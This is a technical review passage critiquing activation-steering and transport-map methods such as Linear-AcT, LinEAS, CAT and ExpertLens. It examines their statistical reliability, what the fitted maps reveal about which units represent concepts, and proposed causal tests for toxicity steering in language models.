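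The CAT paper reports that linear steering often degrades images from harmless prompts. In its examples, Linear-AcT and a mean shift either leave the harmful content in place or change the scene. CAT instead first checks whether a layer's average activation lies in the unsafe region. If it does, a small neural network computes one shift from that average, and CAT adds it at every position, which leaves the differences between positions within that layer unchanged. According to the paper, CAT greatly reduces the rate of unsafe images while preserving image quality.

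The explanation for Linear-AcT's weakness is less convincing. In a two-dimensional test, the unsafe points form a horizontal oval and the safe points a vertical one with the same centre. Chrabąszcz and colleagues say that Linear-AcT fails because it can't rotate the oval and squeezes it into a thin strip. But rescaling each axis is enough. If the source has standard deviations of 3 and 1 along the two axes and the target has 1 and 3, slopes of 1/3 and 3 turn one normal distribution exactly into the other. A correct fit should find approximately those slopes, so the strip suggests a problem with how they fitted Linear-AcT. Diagonal ovals would have been harder, as would their crescents and separate clusters, which a separate affine map for each unit can't reshape correctly.

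Rodríguez and colleagues check the transport support separately for each unit, so an unusual value switches off the map only for that unit. Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead describe steering an activation vector only if the value of every unit falls within that unit's allowed range. With 2,300 unsafe examples and 1,000 independent units, about 58% of new unsafe vectors would fail this condition even if the ranges covered all observed values. Real units are correlated, which lowers that share, but a baseline with this condition could miss unsafe prompts that the original Linear-AcT would steer.

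## What the maps reveal about the model

Papers call transport maps "interpretable" in three senses. The strength $\lambda$ may have a clear meaning, each unit's slope and offset may have a clear meaning, or the units that a map changes may show how the model represents a concept.

The easiest claim to accept is that the strength parameter $\lambda$ is interpretable. Rodríguez and colleagues call it interpretable because it gives the fraction of the way that an activation moves towards its transported value. This is true by definition for a map between any two distributions, so it gives no information about the network. $\lambda$ also can't be used to predict how much the text will change, since moving activations half the distance need not produce half the effect.

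### Reading a slope and an offset

A slope below 1 brings a unit's activations closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. The offset is harder to interpret because it is the value the map sends an activation of zero to, not the distance a typical activation moves. These four maps have the same offset and act on a unit whose source mean is 2.

| Slope $\omega$ | Offset $\beta$ | New mean | Effect on the unit |
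|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Fixes every activation at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Halves the spread and keeps the mean |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Raises every activation by 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Doubles the spread and raises the mean by 3 |

Writing the Linear-AcT map as $T(a)=m_b+\omega(a-m_a)$ separates the change in mean from the change in spread. To compare units, one should divide the change in mean by the unit's standard deviation, because units with large activations tend to have large offsets, but the slope $\omega$ can be compared directly.

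Many of these numbers are unreliable when estimated from small samples. Suppose a unit has the same normal distribution on source and target text. With 32 examples per side, the standard error is about 0.18 for the fitted slope and 0.25 of the unit's standard deviation for the difference in means. With 500 per side, these standard errors fall to about 0.045 and 0.063. A slope of 1.1 from 32 sentences per side is therefore weak evidence that the spreads differ. In a model with 100,000 steered units, nearly 5,000 would have a mean difference larger than two standard errors by chance alone.

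The meaning of the slope and offset also depends on the fitting method. Under sequential fitting, a later layer's slope and offset describe only the difference that remains after the earlier maps. LinEAS slopes also compensate for later layers. In the earlier example of joint training, the best slope for both units was 1/3 even though each unit had identical source and target distributions, so that slope did not indicate a narrower target. The simple interpretation works best for maps fitted separately to the unmodified model, but these maps are also the most likely to overshoot when used together.

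### What the distribution plots check

For their plots of toxic, non-toxic and transported activations, Rodríguez and colleagues chose the unit with the highest score in each of five layers. The score is

$$\bar c=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i\big(b_{(i)}-\omega a_{(i)}-\beta\big)^2}{|m_b-m_a|+\sigma_a+\sigma_b}.$$

As printed, the numerator is the error left after the map, which would make the plotted units some of the hardest cases for Linear-AcT. However, the stated purpose of the score was to pick units whose source and target distributions differ, and this formula gives zero to a unit whose two distributions have the same shape but lie far apart. If the researchers instead used the error before the map, the plots show units with a lot to correct, which is a less demanding test. The score also favours units with large activations, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten multiplies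 its score by ten.

Each plot covers a single unit, so it can't reveal wrong correlations between units. A stricter check would train a classifier on activation vectors from a whole layer to tell transported toxic ones from non-toxic ones. Accuracy near 50% on new sentences would suggest that the joint distributions match too. But even a perfect match would only confirm that the map works as designed, without explaining what the units do in the model.

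### Where sparse maps concentrate

Sparse LinEAS maps seem more promising for that purpose, since steering about 1% of units can be enough to reduce toxicity. In the LinEAS preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues examined which layers of Gemma2-2B contain the steered units, using the five concepts from their test of inducing two concepts at once. Among the normalisation layers after the feed-forward blocks, the steered units were concentrated in layers 14 to 16 when penalties made the maps sparse within each layer. These layers are just past the middle of the model's 26 blocks. When the maps were dense within layers, the favoured layers were 5, 8 and 9. Some of the normalisation layers after the attention blocks were also favoured over others.

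The preprint concludes that some layers are crucial whatever the concept. This may be right, but the layers selected change with the penalty, so they can't simply be where the model stores its concepts. A correction in an early layer carries through to later layers and can partly replace a correction there. Which correction is kept depends on how the penalty weighs many small changes against a few large ones.

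The agreement between concepts is also weaker evidence than it looks. All five maps used the same 50 general sentences as their source, so any peculiarity of those sentences affects every map. Even if a unit were unrelated to all of the concepts, its estimated mean shifts for two of them would have a correlation of 0.5, because half of the noise in each shift comes from the shared source. Fitting each map with a separate sample of general sentences would remove this problem.

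The scale of the activations matters too. Consider one unit with slope 1 and a gap $\delta$ between its source and target means. Ignoring its effect on later layers, LinEAS chooses the offset that minimises

$$(\delta-\beta)^2+s|\beta| ,$$

where $s$ is the weight of the penalty. The offset is zero unless the gap exceeds $s/2$, however large or small the unit's spread is. With $s=0.2$, a unit with a gap of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gets no map, although its two distributions barely overlap. A unit with a gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5 does get one, although its distributions are almost the same. Layers with large activations could therefore attract maps for reasons unrelated to the concept. Repeating the fit after scaling every unit to the same spread would test this.

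Rodriguez and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the penalty can select both neurons and layers, but they mention only neurons in the final version's abstract.

### Similar words, similar maps

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether maps for related concepts resemble each other. They took 83 word pairs, made from 94 words, from MEN, a dataset of 3,000 pairs with human similarity ratings, and trained a LinEAS map on Gemma2-2B for each word. For each pair, they measured the similarity of the two maps' offsets and, separately, of their slopes. They then correlated these similarities with the human ratings.

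The reported correlation was strong, and a suitable sparsity penalty made it stronger. For the offsets, the best setting combined a penalty of $10^{-3}$ on individual parameters with one of $10^{-4}$ on whole layers. For the slopes, the best setting had a penalty of $10^{-4}$ on individual parameters and none on layers, so selecting layers wasn't necessary there.

With 83 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.72. Small differences between penalty settings are therefore uncertain, and choosing the best setting on the same pairs makes it look better than it would on new ones.

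A larger problem is that the result may come partly from the example sentences. Sentences about dogs and cats share words such as "fur" and "vet", while sentences about dogs and bridges mostly don't. Counting the words in each set, without a language model, would probably give some correlation with human ratings. We can learn about Gemma2-2B from the maps only to the extent that they correlate better with those ratings than the word counts do.

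### Expert units and human judgements

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), another group at Apple, tested more directly whether units found by steering methods are interpretable. In *ExpertLens*, they used the procedure behind Det to find each concept's expert units. For each unit, they ranked sentences by activation and computed the average precision, which is 1 if all the sentences about the concept come first. Units with an average precision above a chosen threshold counted as experts. They measured the similarity of two concepts as the number of experts the concepts share divided by the number that belong to either.

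The first version of *ExpertLens* applied this to the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The overlap between expert sets agreed with human similarity judgements significantly better than word embeddings (vectors that represent words) did, and almost as well as people agreed with one another. The experts also reflected a hierarchy of concepts. For instance, "animal" shared experts with "dog" and "cat". This pattern disappeared when the researchers assigned words to categories at random. Specific concepts overlapped more with each other than with their category. For example, "motorcycle" was closer to "bicycle" than to "vehicle".

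These results are good evidence that the choice of experts isn't arbitrary. However, the smallest models did almost as well as the largest, and the pattern appeared after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The researchers suggest that the test may be too easy to reveal differences between the models.

The location of the experts depends on the selection rule, much as it does for LinEAS. At a threshold of 0.5, the feed-forward blocks have more experts in deeper layers. At 0.9, which keeps only highly specialised units, there are more in earlier layers.

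ExpertLens provides evidence that the units that detect a concept, called experts, are interpretable, but a transport map wouldn't necessarily select the same units. The paper also doesn't activate the experts to see what the model would write. It considers Linear-AcT for this but rejects it because Linear-AcT changes every unit. A sparse LinEAS map would avoid that problem.

### One unit, several concepts

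Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, such as elephants, French verbs and legal disclaimers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for units in GPT-2. The explanations closely matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 units but failed for the vast majority. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) defines as a model representing more features than it has dimensions.

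A transport map can't show whether a unit is specific to one concept, because each map compares only two sets of text. A unit in the elephant map may seem specific to elephants only because nobody has compared its activations on other text.

One test would be to fit sparse maps for many unrelated concepts, each with its own source sentences, and count the units they share. Two random selections of 1,000 units out of 100,000 would share about ten. If the elephant and football maps shared 500, those units would be better described as general controls over the topic. It would also help to score how clearly a unit's activation distributions for several concepts separate, as Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues do for Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*.

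### A different choice of coordinates

The units are one possible set of coordinates for a layer's activation vector. In the earlier example of two units whose correlation flips from +0.8 to −0.8, maps fitted to each unit separately change nothing. If we use the units' sum and difference as coordinates, the best slopes are 1/3 and 3. An analyst would conclude that neither coordinate matters in the first case and that both matter in the second, although the model and the data are the same.

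This objection is stronger for some layers than for others. Inside a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role. In the residual stream, little besides the normalisation factors distinguishes the units from any other set of axes.

It also affects the MEN result. When slopes are close to 1, the offsets are differences in means, and the angle between two such vectors stays the same when the coordinates are rotated. A correlation between offsets and human ratings could therefore show that similar words need similar shifts, even if individual units have no special role. Sparsity improved the correlation, which is better evidence that individual units matter, but the improvement may have come from removing noise.

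Fitting equally sparse maps in three sets of coordinates would separate these explanations: the original units, a random rotation of them, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the rotated maps agree with human ratings as well as the original ones do, the units aren't special. Fedzechkina and colleagues have made part of this comparison for expert units. In the 2026 journal version of ExpertLens, they report that experts match human judgements better than autoencoder features do, but they don't mention a random rotation in the abstract.

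An advantage of autoencoder features is that nobody has to choose the concept in advance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studies such features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It steers with them mainly to check that they have the expected effect, and doesn't rigorously compare them with other steering methods.

### Whether another run picks the same units

If several groups of units can produce the same effect, the group selected by a sparsity penalty may be almost arbitrary. The LinEAS preprint repeats its sparsity experiment with three random seeds, but it compares the runs by toxicity, perplexity and MMLU, not by the units selected, so the runs could give the same toxicity with different units.

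The related method in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) learns sparse factors that strengthen or weaken activation vectors. More training or a weaker penalty makes these factors larger. A stronger penalty leaves fewer of them, which makes the result easier to interpret but not necessarily a more accurate explanation.

Refitting the map on new sentences from the same source and target distributions would test whether LinEAS selects the same units each time. The overlap can be measured as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in at least one. For two random selections of 1,000 units out of 100,000, it would be about 0.005. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that their expert representations are stable across models and datasets. LinEAS's selections would need to be similarly stable before they could count as a finding about the model.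 Changing only the random seed wouldn't be enough, because the same quirks of the 32 sentences would affect every run.

Autoencoder features have the same problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that papers should routinely report how well features match between runs. They reach an average correlation of about 0.80 between matched features with one type of autoencoder, so high consistency is possible with suitable design choices.

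### From a difference to a cause

Toxic comments may contain more capital letters and exclamation marks than polite ones. A unit that tracks capital letters would then have different source and target distributions, so it would get a map even if it played no part in producing insults.

Labels based on activations can also be misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that some autoencoder features behaved as labeled. For example, clamping a feature for regret and mourning at a high value consistently made the output sad. But for many others, neither the texts that activated them nor the effects of steering matched the label. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight experts a tool for steering an image model's features. All eight began testing their hypotheses by intervening, and six based their trust mainly on how the model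 responded, not just on whether an explanation sounded plausible.

Transport maps need to be tested with an experiment like the one in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025). That paper identified units in Llama 3 that seemed important for recognising parts of speech, then disabled either those units or randomly chosen units of the same kind. Disabling the selected units changed the model's answer for 46.3% of verbs, compared with 4.5% for random units. For adjectives the figures were 59.2% and 4.1%, and for nouns 22.3% and 4.9%.

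For LinEAS, a test would compare the selected 1% of units with random sets of the same size from the same layers, with maps trained for just as long. The random maps should also move activations about as far, because any large disturbance can change the text. If the random maps reduced toxicity equally well at the same perplexity, we would learn little from which units were selected. If they had almost no effect, the selected units would clearly have a special influence on toxicity.

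Even then, other units might play the same role in the unmodified model. One could test this by steering every unit except the selected ones. If toxicity still fell as much, the selected units would be a convenient place to intervene, but not the only units through which the model produces toxic text.
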